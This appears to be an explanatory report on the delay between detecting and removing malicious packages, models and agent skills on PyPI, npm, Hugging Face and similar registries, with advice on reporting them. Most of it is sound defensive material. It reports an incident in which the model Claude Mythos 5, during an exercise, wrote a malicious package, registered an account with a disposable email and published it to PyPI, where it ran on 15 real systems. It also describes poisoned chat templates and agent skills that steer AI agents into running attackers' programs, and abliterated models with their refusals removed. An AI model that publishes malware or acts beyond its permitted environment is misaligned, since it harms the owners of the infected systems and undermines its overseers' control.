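# The gap between detecting and removing malicious AI packages, models and datasets

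## What registries host and how the delay before removal is divided

A package registry is a public service from which software tools download code by name. When a developer installs a library, the installer also downloads every other package the library needs. Model hubs serve the same purpose for AI models and datasets. Since late 2025, new marketplaces have distributed agent skills, which are folders of instructions that an AI agent loads to perform a task.

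Almost anyone can publish an artifact (a package release, a model file, a dataset or a skill) on these registries, and some people publish malware. The malware stays available, and people keep installing it, until somebody finds it, somebody reports it to the registry, and the registry removes it.

### Who can publish what

npm, which GitHub runs, serves JavaScript packages. Its publication model is open, with "minimal gatekeeping", in the words of *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). PyPI, the Python Package Index, does the same for Python, the language of most AI software. Toda and Mori (2026), in *CHASE*, put its size at nearly 640,000 packages and note that anyone may upload. Between 700 and 800 new projects arrive every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026.

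Both registries check who is publishing a package more closely than what it contains. PyPI has required two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) from publishers since the start of 2024. npm is tightening its rules on publishing tokens, the credentials that let an automated system publish without a person logging in. Under the plan in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), tokens that skip two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish a package directly from about January 2027, and a human will have to approve the release. This change makes a stolen token less useful but does little to stop a stranger from opening an account and uploading malware.

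Hugging Face, the largest model hub, hosts models and datasets as repositories. Its *Hub documentation* describes these as Git-based, meaning that they are folders with a recorded history of changes. A "model" on the hub is therefore a folder rather than a single file, and it can hold weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration files and ordinary Python programs. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the hub reached 13 million users in 2025 and that its public repositories included more than 2 million models and half a million datasets. The hub has kept growing, and on 26 November 2026 Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

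Agent skills are the newest of these artifacts. A skill is a plain-language instruction file with optional scripts and reference material. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products have since adopted it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts hundreds of thousands of skills on community marketplaces and reports that the major marketplaces require no security review before publication.

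### When a stranger's code runs

When a developer runs `npm install` for one package, npm also downloads the packages it depends on, and their dependencies in turn. Any of these packages may include an install script, a small program that prepares the package for use. Until July 2026 npm ran all these scripts by default, so a single command could run code from dozens of authors the developer had never heard of. Very few packages need to run an install script, and *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) identifies most of those as packages that compile C or C++ code.

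npm 12 reversed the default. Install scripts in dependencies now run only if the developer has approved them, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) extends the block to packages that npm would otherwise compile automatically without an explicit script. Developers still on late releases of npm 11 see a warning, and the scripts run anyway. Nor does version 12 make a malicious package harmless: its code can still run once the developer's own program loads it.

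On PyPI, too, malicious packages usually act during installation. Of the malicious packages that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports from three months of PyPI uploads, 94.4% acted during installation and another 4.2% when a program imported them. An earlier study that Toda and Mori cite found a combined share of 87.6%. Because most PyPI malware runs before the victim uses the package, blocking it an hour after someone installs it does not protect that person.

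Downloading a model can be dangerous, although it looks safer because a model looks like data. When a developer passes a model's name to `from_pretrained`, the standard loading command in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the library downloads several files from the repository. A stranger's code or instructions can get in at three places.

The weights may be in pickle, an old Python format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that those instructions can import and call other functions, including ones that execute arbitrary code. Opening the file is enough to run that code. PyTorch, the main library for training and running neural networks, therefore made a restricted, weights-only mode the default for its loading command from version 2.6, according to the developers' notice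 *BC-Breaking Change*. Many publishers have also moved to safetensors, a simpler format that Hugging Face designed for weights.

Model repositories can also contain code. Some models have a design that the Transformers library doesn't support, so their developers include Python files that define it. Transformers is supposed to run those files only if the user sets the option `trust_remote_code` to true, and they then have the same privileges as any other program on the machine. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. That small share includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, which gives people a legitimate reason to turn the option on.

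The option has also failed. In June 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file run an attacker's code even with the option off, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported. Three months later CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) described another fault, in which the library saved a stranger's Python files to disk before asking for consent. This fault is milder because saving a file does not run it, but users still had reason to expect the library to ask first.

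The third place is the chat template, a small program that comes with a language model and turns each conversation into the exact text the model reads. The software that runs the template usually confines it tightly, so it can't easily take over the machine by itself, but it can add instructions that the user never sees. Düzgün found templates on Hugging Face that steered an AI agent towards running a program, or made the model show its user a command to run. These attacks work only if an agent with access to the machine runs the program or the user runs the command.

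Some datasets used to include code as well, in a loading script that fetched and arranged the data. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, staff switched off the site's data viewer for such datasets because people were abusing it. Later versions of Hugging Face's datasets library dropped the scripts.

A skill's plain-language instructions can themselves be the attack, because the agent follows them with whatever access its user has given it. A skill can also bundle ordinary scripts, but a scanner that looks for suspicious code will miss an attack written only in English. Li and colleagues add that a user typically approves a skill once, at installation, and that the approval persists.

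No single scanner covers all these carriers of malicious code. Siddiq and colleagues ran four tools of the kind Hugging Face uses on the repositories they had collected, and the tools flagged nothing in the Python code that runs when a model is loaded. Those tools mainly inspect saved model files rather than the code stored alongside them, so the lack of findings is weak evidence that the code was clean.

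### Two words that need splitting

People use "AI-related malware" for different things. It can mean a malicious model, dataset or skill, such as the five malicious models in Düzgün's scan or a fake OpenAI model. It can also mean an ordinary package that targets people who build or use AI. Security Point Break's *‘Malware-Slop’ npm Package Targets Claude AI User Files* (2026) describes an npm package that read files from a directory where Anthropic's Claude keeps user uploads and sent them to GitHub. The hijacked releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, are another example of this second kind.

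Sometimes an AI agent creates the malicious artifact. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security exercise that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. During the exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious Python package and uploaded it to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it. A later assessment by Anthropic adds that the model published three versions, from an account it had registered with a disposable email address. One of the 15 systems was a security company's malware scanner, so download counts can overstate the number of victims.

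These categories overlap, and a delay measured in one doesn't apply to another. The package that stole Claude users' files went through npm, so npm's staff and procedures determined how quickly it could be removed. Removing a malicious model from Hugging Face depends on a different company with different procedures. The same company can remove an upload whether a human or an agent wrote it, though agents may well change how many malicious uploads arrive.

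"Malicious" also has two meanings. Some artifacts attack whoever loads them, for example by stealing passwords or opening the machine to an intruder. Others are models built to produce harmful output. A model tuned to write phishing emails or make sexual images of real people may be safe for its user to load and run, so a malware scanner should find nothing in it. Whether to remove it depends on the hub's content rules, and that decision is more open to dispute than removing a password stealer.

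An artifact can have either property or both. The largest campaign in Düzgün's scan consisted of two "uncensored" models (altered to refuse fewer requests) with a remote-access trojan hidden in their files. Some hubs' users want uncensored models, but nobody downloading one wants the trojan. Poisoned chat templates are harder to classify because they do harm through the model's output, but they belong to the first kind because they target the person running the model. The delays that matter for security are those in removing artifacts of this first kind.

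### From upload to the last surviving copy

The life of a malicious artifact has seven moments worth telling apart. The times in the table belong to an invented PyPI package, tensor-tidy.

| Moment | What happens | tensor-tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The attacker publishes the malicious version | Monday 09:00 |
| Detection | A person or a scanner first flags it | Monday 09:20 |
| First report | The registry receives its first notice | Wednesday 10:00 |
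| Containment | Normal installs and downloads stop | Wednesday 11:00 |
| Removal | The registry deletes or permanently disables it | Thursday 15:00 |
| Advisory | A public, machine-readable notice names the bad version | Thursday 17:00 |
| Last surviving copy | The last cache, mirror or machine loses its copy | Unknown |

A security company's scanner checks every new upload to PyPI and flags a package called tensor-tidy 20 minutes after it appears. The flag joins a queue of several dozen, most of them false alarms. An analyst opens it on Tuesday afternoon, sees that the package steals passwords, and blocks it for the company's paying customers. No one tells PyPI until the evidence has been written up on Wednesday morning. An hour later, PyPI quarantines the package, which hides it from installers while staff investigate.

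Three intervals follow from the table. Detection time, from upload to first report, was 49 hours in this case. Response time, from first report to containment, was one hour. Exposure time is their sum, 50 hours, and is the one that matters to somebody about to install the package. PyPI used the same division in its account of the LiteLLM attack.

"Detection time" is a slightly awkward name, since it ends when the registry hears about the malware, not when somebody first spots it. But a detection that nobody reports to the registry protects only the detector's own customers. The security company could truthfully say that it caught tensor-tidy in 20 minutes and PyPI that it responded within an hour of the report, even though everyone except the company's customers could install the package for two days.

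The queue in the example is realistic. *MalGuard* (2025) tested a detector for PyPI on 64,348 packages from about five weeks of uploads, and the detector flagged 144. Two of the researchers reviewed the flagged packages separately, and an outside expert rechecked the suspicious ones. They confirmed 113 as malicious and reported those to PyPI. Of the other 31, 25 were users' test demos and six were pranks. A registry therefore has to have someone review flagged packages or rely on the detector alone. Model hubs have the same difficulty. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page on a commercial tool that checks its files, warns that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

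Scanning can be a small part of the delay. Toda and Mori's detector took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a server with one Nvidia H100 chip, and wrongly flagged 0.08% of harmless packages. At that rate, 750 new projects a day would take roughly 56 hours of computing, which three such servers could handle. New versions of existing projects would add considerably to the load, and some packages take much longer than the median. The detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* averaged 34 seconds. Scanning soon after upload therefore looks practical, and when a scanner does flag a package, hours or days of delay probably come from the later steps.

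Sometimes nobody flags a malicious package. Toda and Mori describe one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and sat on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A faster response from PyPI would not have shortened that period much.

It can also be unclear when the delay begins. Before hijacking axios, a popular JavaScript library, an attacker published a clean version of a second package and waited eighteen hours before publishing the malicious one, according to *npm's defaults are bad*. Counting from the package's first appearance would add those eighteen hours to the exposure, although nobody was in danger yet, so the count should start with the malicious version. This rule is harder to apply to the two models with the hidden trojan, because their uploader planted the program first and later changed the chat templates to activate it. The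 files contained malware from the first day, so a scanner could have caught them then, but the full attack began with the change.

First reports are harder to date than uploads. Registries show when a version was uploaded, but reports usually arrive privately, and outsiders learn when one was made only if the reporter or the registry publishes the time. An outside researcher can therefore often estimate the exposure time without being able to tell how much of it the registry caused.

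Containment ends exposure on the registry, but mirrors, which are separate servers that copy a registry's files, may continue to serve the artifact. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports more than 4,500 malicious packages on the major PyPI mirrors. The researchers told the mirrors' maintainers about malicious packages they had newly discovered only after PyPI had confirmed and removed them, which kept the details private while the packages were still live on PyPI.

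## Who can remove an artifact, and what each kind of removal does

Only a registry's operator can remove someone else's upload, so anyone who finds malware there has to persuade the registry's staff to act. Maintainers have some power to remove their own packages, which matters most after a hijack, when the legitimate owner wants to remove a malicious release. Some registries limit that power because removing a package can break other people's software.

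### PyPI

The non-profit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. A small group of administrators, mostly volunteers, assesses malware reports and decides what to remove. In 2024 they had one full-time security colleague, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine*, and no team on duty around the clock, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*.

Until August 2024, PyPI administrators' main tool was to delete the whole project from the database, and they often also barred anyone from reusing its name. They can reconstruct some deleted records, but the work is slow and tricky, so they reserve it for severe emergencies. When a report was doubtful, they therefore had to either delete a project that might be harmless or leave one that might be malicious online until somebody had time to investigate.

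PyPI administrators can quarantine a project as a reversible first step. PyPI then removes the project from the "simple index", the listing that installers such as pip read, so an ordinary `pip install` fails. The owner can't change a quarantined project, but the owner and security researchers can see its status. Administrators often do this work at night or on holiday, so PyPI built the controls to work from a phone.

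After investigating, an administrator either deletes the project or clears it. A cleared project becomes installable again with its history intact. PyPI records that it has left quarantine instead of resetting its status, and an administrator can quarantine it again if new evidence turns up.

In the first months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed it after the administrators got in touch. The low number of reversals suggests that the administrators chose well. PyPI was then considering an automatic quarantine, but the figure is a poor guide to how many innocent projects that would catch, because the administrators had picked these projects by hand.

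Quarantine applies to a whole project, which is its weakness. This suits the usual malicious upload, which has a single release of one or two files. But if an attacker hijacks a library with 200 clean releases and publishes a malicious 201st, quarantining the library blocks all 201. A company that rebuilds a server during the quarantine using a two-year-old clean release gets an error. The library's owner cannot delete the bad release and reopen the rest, because the quarantine has frozen the project, so everyone has to wait for an administrator.

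PyPI considered quarantining individual releases but postponed the idea because it would have made the code more complex and hijacks of mature projects were rare. It promised to watch closely for such hijacks. The decision was sensible when nearly all reports concerned throwaway projects, but hijacks like LiteLLM's have made it look less so.

Owners can delete their own projects without asking anyone. They can also "yank" a release, a milder step that PyPI designed for releases with mistakes. Installers skip a yanked release unless the user has asked for exactly that version. Yanking is too weak for malware because many companies specify exact versions to keep their builds consistent, and they would go on installing the yanked release.

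### npm

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs npm, so employees of a large company hold the removal power that PyPI gives mainly to volunteers. npm's open-source terms let administrators delete any content they consider unacceptable, without notice if they suspect a breach of the rules. The terms forbid malicious code, even when uploaded for research, but allow tools that openly assist security research.

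Under npm's policy, its security team confirms each malware report, removes the package, publishes a placeholder under the same name, issues an advisory and decides whether to ban the uploader. The placeholder is harmless and carries the standard notice from npm's *security-holder* that the original "contained malicious code". It occupies the name so that another attacker can't claim it and reach people whose software still requests the old package.

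npm's staff can also remove single versions. When an attacker hijacked axios in March 2026, they removed the two malicious versions and left the rest of the library alone. SOCRadar, a security company, accordingly listed the older versions as safe to use. The package that carried the malware, plain-crypto-js, had no honest purpose, and npm replaced it with a placeholder, according to the timeline from Endor Labs, another security company. Axios users could go back to the previous version straight away, whereas a project-wide quarantine would have stopped them from installing axios at all.

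Maintainers have much less freedom to remove packages. npm lets them withdraw a newly created package within 72 hours if no other package on the registry depends on it. After 72 hours, they can withdraw it only if it still has no dependents, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, and has a single owner. Nobody can undo an unpublish or reuse the version number. A maintainer who withdraws every version must wait 24 hours before publishing anything new under that name.

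These limits date from 2016, when a developer withdrew a tiny package called left-pad and broke software across the web. npm then let maintainers unpublish a version themselves only within 24 hours of publishing it. The limit later became 72 hours, and anyone who missed it had to write to support. These became the most common support requests, so npm (2020) let maintainers withdraw older packages that met certain conditions.

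The rules protect users from a maintainer who withdraws a package in anger or by accident. They also prevent the maintainers of popular packages, whose hijacking would do the most damage, from removing malicious releases themselves. In May 2026, malicious versions of libraries from TanStack, a widely used group of JavaScript libraries, were published on npm. Other packages depended on most of the affected libraries, so the maintainers could only deprecate the malicious versions and, as InfoQ (2026) reported, work with npm's security team to remove the files from the registry. A deprecated version carries a warning but can still be installed. The TanStack malware ran during installation, so it could have infected a developer's machine at about the same time the warning appeared.

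A hijack can also leave a project's maintainers with less access than the attacker. According to Datadog Security Labs, one of the axios project's collaborators had an access problem during the attack and had to ask npm to revoke the malicious versions and the stolen tokens.

In 2026 GitHub added two ways to act before anyone installs malware. The first, which it described in June in *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026), is a read-only mode that stops a high-impact account from publishing or creating tokens for 72 hours. It targets attackers who take over an account, change its email address and then publish malicious versions. Packages from the account stay installable, so people can still install a malicious version that is already published. The mode might also hinder a legitimate owner who wants to withdraw that version.

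The second is a scan before publication. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes a system in which npm, from July, checks new uploads before anyone can install them. The check usually takes about five minutes. npm then publishes the package, holds it for human review, or blocks it. If npm blocks a package, the publisher may get a notice and a chance to appeal. Maintainers can't deprecate or unpublish a version during the scan, so anyone who spots a hijacked release in those first minutes has to wait for the result.

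OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that GitHub must have automated blocking, which it had recently called too risky, because nobody can review hundreds of packages a day within five minutes each. In April 2026, GitHub engineer Zachary Steindler had written that a person confirmed every detection before GitHub acted, because wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishers a day. OpenSourceMalware's argument is plausible but not conclusive, because five minutes is the typical delay for all packages, most of which are clean, and doubtful ones can wait longer for a reviewer. GitHub has published neither an error rate nor a time limit for appeals, so a maintainer can't tell how long a mistaken block would last.

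### Hugging Face and smaller registries

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company's staff to remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if they have a concern about it, and to close accounts with or without a reason.

The company's content policy is more specific. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, has a copy dated April 2025 and last captured in October 2026. Under the policy, as excerpted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" is subject to immediate action. A model file with a hidden trojan clearly qualifies. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* explains that staff can also act on content outside the listed categories when developments in AI create new risks.

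ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* reproduces the policy's list of available responses, of which removal is only one. Staff may ask the uploader to change the content. They may also lower its ranking, mark it as unsuitable for some audiences, restrict interactions with it, disable access to it, or suspend the account. The policy sets no deadline for resolving complaints about these decisions.

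Disabling can be temporary. In the public exchange *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member posting as no-mad told the owners of a Space (an application that runs on Hugging Face's servers) that their image gallery broke the policy. The owners could still open and edit the Space while it was disabled for everyone else. They deleted the gallery, and the staff member restored the rest. This resembles a PyPI quarantine, except that the owner can make the repair.

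A weaker measure than removal is to warn users. Hugging Face displays malware scan results on its model pages, where users can check them before downloading, as noted in *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. These warnings help only people who look at the page, and a program that loads a model by name doesn't open it.

Owners can delete a repository or make it private at any time, without the conditions npm imposes. Deleting only a bad file leaves it in the repository's earlier revisions, which anyone can still request.

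On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). The deal has not closed, although it has often been described as done. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. The deal still needs regulators' approval, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's stock-market filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026).

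The agreement doesn't change who can remove a model today. Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and every make of chip, and says Nvidia can help improve its safety, but he doesn't mention moderation. Once the sale closes, Nvidia will own the company that writes the content policy and could change that policy.

Two smaller registries work the same way. Ollama, which makes a popular program for running language models on a personal computer, controls the library from which the program downloads them. The OpenClaw project, which develops an open-source AI agent, controls ClawHub, where the agent's users find skills. A researcher who finds something malicious in either registry depends on the operator to remove it.

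### Comparing the actions

In a news story, "removed" can mean almost any of these measures. Somebody about to install an artifact mainly needs to know whether the measure stops the installation. Somebody who relies on a hijacked package also needs to know whether the older, clean versions remain available.

| Action | Do new installs stop? | Can it be undone? | Do clean older versions stay available? |
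|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label, including npm deprecation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yank (PyPI) | Partly: requests for that exact version still work | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublish (npm maintainer) | Yes | No | Yes, if the maintainer withdraws only the bad version |
| Quarantine (PyPI) | Yes | Yes, by an administrator | No |
| Disabling (Hugging Face) | Yes, for everyone but the owner | Yes, by staff | No, if staff disable the whole repository |
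| Deletion by the registry | Yes | Rarely | Yes for a single version, no for a whole project |
| Account ban | Not necessarily: staff may have to remove the uploads separately | Yes, if staff reinstate the account | Depends on what staff do with the uploads |
| Suspension of new registrations | No | Yes | Yes |

The last measure, for floods of malicious uploads, is to stop accepting new accounts or projects for a few hours, which gives the registry's staff time to clear what has already arrived. Existing accounts may still be able to publish, so the pause doesn't help when an attacker has hijacked one.

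After a hijack, a registry needs to block the malicious version immediately and reversibly, without blocking the other versions. No single action in the table does all of this. PyPI's quarantine is reversible but blocks the other versions too. npm can remove only the malicious version, but its staff must be fairly sure it is malicious first.

### Removing a model for what it can produce

Models that could help their users attack others are harder to judge than ordinary malware. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a language model whose weights anyone can download. The uploader, who goes by Audnai, had advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration means altering the part of a model that makes it refuse requests.

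Many similar models stayed on the hub. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Audnai still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 there in November, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another uploader, dealignai, offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types). In July the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

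The case for removal starts from what such models can do. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. The 12% figure measures GLM-5.3's own capability, so it is as much an argument against hosting the original as against hosting Audnai's version. The second result is more directly relevant to abliteration. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that giving everyone a finished model is a considerable step beyond that.

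A model without safeguards can also have lawful uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, says that removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine". People who test their own company's defences need working attack code, and a model that refuses to write it is useless to them. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

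Hugging Face's policy restricts models "designed" for break-ins, but whether a model fits that description depends on its maker's purpose, which nobody can read from the weights. The policy also restricts content that attempts to generate malicious code, which on a literal reading could cover almost any model that is good at programming. The most usable evidence of purpose is therefore the uploader's own description. By that standard, Hugging Face was right to remove Audnai's model, and it is hard to see why dealignai's should have stayed. However, an uploader can easily evade the standard by deleting the words "offensive cyber" from the title and publishing the same weights again.

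Hugging Face may not be aiming for a uniform rule. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes an approach that weighs the tensions in each context and leaves room for discussion within the company and with its users. This allows for judgement in difficult cases, but someone reporting a model can't easily predict what the staff will do.

npm has tried to handle a similar problem with paperwork. Its July 2026 policy on "dual-use" content, meaning code with both legitimate and harmful uses, permits tools such as penetration-testing kits. In return, npm requires the maintainer to label the package, include a file explaining its legitimate purpose, and publish it by a method that involves two-factor authentication. The label doesn't make malware acceptable, and staff can still review the package. GitHub is more relaxed about the source code that it hosts outside npm, where it assumes good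 intentions and restricts such material only rarely. npm gives the automatic installation of dependencies as its reason for being stricter.

OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will ever fill in the form, so the burden falls on honest researchers. That is surely true, but the form is there mainly to stop npm's scanner from blocking those researchers by default. OpenSourceMalware also calls the label permanent, but under the policy a maintainer can drop it if npm's staff approve.

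A similar form would be less useful to model hubs. A penetration-testing kit's author can list its functions, but an abliterated model will attempt whatever its user asks for.

When one hub removes content, users can also move it to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Its users worked together to archive the models and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media reported finding 5,000 of them.

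### What the law requires of a host

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main law on how hosts must treat reports of illegal content, and it applies to services with users in the EU even if the company is based elsewhere. The law firm Cooley (2025) summarises the relevant duties. A host must provide an easy way to report illegal content and tell whoever reported it what the host decided. If the host takes the content down or suspends an account, it must give the affected user its reasons. Platforms must also accept complaints about a decision for six months, and users can take a dispute to a certified independent body, whose rulings aren't binding. The Act exempts small companies from the duties on complaints and independent dispute settlement.

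Hugging Face's policy reflects these rules. Users can complain to the company about a moderation decision and, if still dissatisfied, go to one of the independent bodies. Hugging Face promises to take part in good faith, according to the wording ConductAtlas archived.

The Act requires hosts to handle reports of malware in a timely way but sets no deadline in hours. A host that knows about illegal content and fails to act promptly can lose its protection from liability, so it has reason to answer a well-documented report quickly. The Act does not require registries to scan every upload. Its reporting duties also concern illegal content, and an uncensored language model may not be illegal.

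A newer EU ban covers AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. It is part of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Somebody who builds a nudification app from a model on Hugging Face would fall within that wording. The ban probably doesn't reach a hub that only stores model weights uploaded by someone else, because the AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, which needs further parts such as a user interface. A nudification Space would be a harder case for Hugging Face, because the company's own servers run the finished application.

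## Reporting a suspicious artifact and verifying the report

A registry's staff check a malware report before they remove anything, and a careful reporter can do much of that work for them.

### What to put in a report

The reporter should first keep a copy of the artifact, because its uploader can delete or alter it at any time and the registry will delete it if the report succeeds. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that its researchers had to recover 4,547 versions from mirrors to build their collection of npm malware, because npm no longer served them.

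Downloading the archive as a plain file is safer than using the installer, since installation alone can run a package's malicious code. The reporter should also note the upload time and the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. On Hugging Face, the reporter also needs the identifier of the exact revision, because an owner can keep changing a repository under the same name.

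The report should name every affected version. After a hijack, the staff need to know which releases to delete and which to keep.

Next, the report should point to the harmful lines, which can be almost anywhere in a package. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 malicious PyPI packages. In 35, the harmful code was in `setup.py`, which runs during installation. In another 19 it was in `__init__.py`, which runs when a program imports the package, and in the other 38 it was in other source files. Forty of the packages contained text disguised by encoding or other means, so the report should also explain what any disguised part does.

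Finally, the report should compare the code's behaviour with the package's stated purpose, because sending files to a server is normal for a backup tool but alarming for a calculator. A report on tensor-tidy, the invented package from earlier, might explain that lines 14 to 30 of `setup.py` in version 1.0.2 read the browser's saved passwords and send them to an outside server, although the project page describes only a tool for reshaping arrays. An administrator can check that quickly, but would have to repeat the analysis if the report gave only a scanner's high risk score.

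In 2024, Socket, a security company, relayed PyPI figures showing that administrators spent less than a minute on the report in more than 95% of the cases they resolved within a day. In those cases, therefore, nearly all the delay after a report was submitted came before anyone opened it.

### Where to send it

PyPI used to take malware reports by email. PyPI (2023) acknowledged that this didn't scale because administrators sorted the messages by hand, duplicates were hard to handle, and nobody could automate a takedown. Since 2024, logged-in users have been able to use a web form, which they open by clicking "Report project as malware" in the Security tab of the project's page. In *Reporting a security issue*, PyPI asks for the project's address, an explanation, and a link to the harmful lines in Inspector, a PyPI site for reading a package's files in a browser.

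PyPI requires the login to track reports and limit abuse. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, administrators usually decide on a report within a couple of business days. They may email the reporter with questions about a complicated case, so it helps to check the account's inbox.

Security researchers who report often can apply for access to an API that lets their software file reports directly. PyPI calls these vetted reporters "Observers". Many of them wanted to know what happened to their reports, and PyPI's forum post *PyPI Malware Observation Report Outcomes* invited them to a private preview for sharing results. This feedback is useful because researchers can't correct a detector's false alarms if they never hear about them.

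On npm, the reporter clicks "Report malware" on the package's page. npm asks for a name and email address, the package, all affected versions, and a description with code examples or other references that help its staff confirm the problem. In its security policy, npm promises to review security reports on the next business day and warns that staff are mostly away on US holidays. Support staff who work outside office hours can fix many problems and alert the security team, so a report is worth sending immediately, even on a Friday evening. Reporters aren't paid, because GitHub's *npm Registry* lists malicious packages as ineligible for the company's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws.

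Hugging Face's standard report form is poorly suited to malware. Hugging Face's *Moderation* tells users to open a repository's menu and choose "Report the repository". The available reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other", so someone who finds a password stealer has to choose "other". Submitting the form opens a public discussion, which may warn visitors to the page but also alerts the uploader. A private message to Hugging Face's security team seems better for a live attack, and researchers who find malicious models contact that team directly.

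Signed-in ClawHub users can report an agent skill with the "Report skill" button. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists what the button covers, including malicious skills, suspicious installation instructions and skills that don't declare which credentials they need. Users should report ordinary security flaws to the skill's publisher instead. npm makes the same distinction, because the maintainer of a faulty but non-malicious package is best placed to fix it.

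Reporters can also submit to a community malware database. OpenSourceMalware runs one that requires each report to identify the artifact and explain what it does and why it is malicious. An entry there can warn other defenders, but the reporter should still contact the registry.

### When to warn the public

PyPI asks people not to publicly discuss security flaws in PyPI itself, but its policy doesn't restrict public discussion of malicious projects, so the reporter has to decide when to warn everyone else.

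Delaying a public warning does little harm when the malware is a new package that hardly anyone has heard of. A public post would mainly alert the attacker, who could try again under another name. A hijacked release of a popular library is more urgent, because thousands of people may install it before the registry acts, and they can protect themselves by staying on an older version if they are warned. In that case, the reporter should notify the registry and publish a warning immediately afterwards. The warning needs to include the package's name, the bad versions and a safe version, but not a working copy of the malicious code.

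Public attention can also help a registry respond faster. During the LiteLLM attack, PyPI received 13 reports through its web form, and it credits them with speeding up its response.

An attacker may be able to suppress a warning posted only on the project's own pages. Proulx (2026), who investigated the LiteLLM attack for Boost Security, found that the attacker had used a compromised GitHub account to close the public disclosure. Writing to the maintainer of a hijacked project is also risky because the attacker may be reading the messages.

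### Why registries don't simply trust scanners

A scanner can often detect what code is able to do, but the code's purpose is harder to determine. For example, the JavaScript function `child_process.exec` starts another program. A legitimate package may use it to compile code, while a malicious one may use it to give an intruder control of the machine. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* calls this the gap between capability and intent, and attributes much of the difference between detectors to how they handle it.

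The study ran 11 detectors on the same 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Depending on the tool, 50% to 99.9% of alerts were correct, and the tools caught 44% to 98.7% of the malware. The best overall performer, IntelGuard, looks up reports on known malware and then has a language model judge whether the package's behaviour fits its stated purpose. A second tool that gave the same language model only the code caught 49 percentage points less of the malware.

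Even lists of known malware contain mistakes. While preparing that test, three experts reviewed 7,787 npm versions that earlier datasets and advisories had labelled malicious. They rejected 1,367, more than one in six. The review took about 287 expert-hours, or a little over two minutes per version. The experts could work that fast because two scanners had already located the sensitive operations, so they didn't have to read whole packages. A report that links to the harmful lines saves a registry's reviewer time in the same way.

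Malware is also rare among uploads, which makes a scanner's alerts less reliable than its error rate suggests. Montaruli and colleagues ran a detector on 91,949 packages published on PyPI over 37 days, or about 2,485 a day. They counted 216 as malicious, roughly one in 425. At a setting meant to flag no more than 0.1% of harmless packages, the detector found 92 of the malicious ones and raised 81 false alarms, so almost half its alerts were wrong. It averaged about 2.5 correct alerts and two false ones a day.

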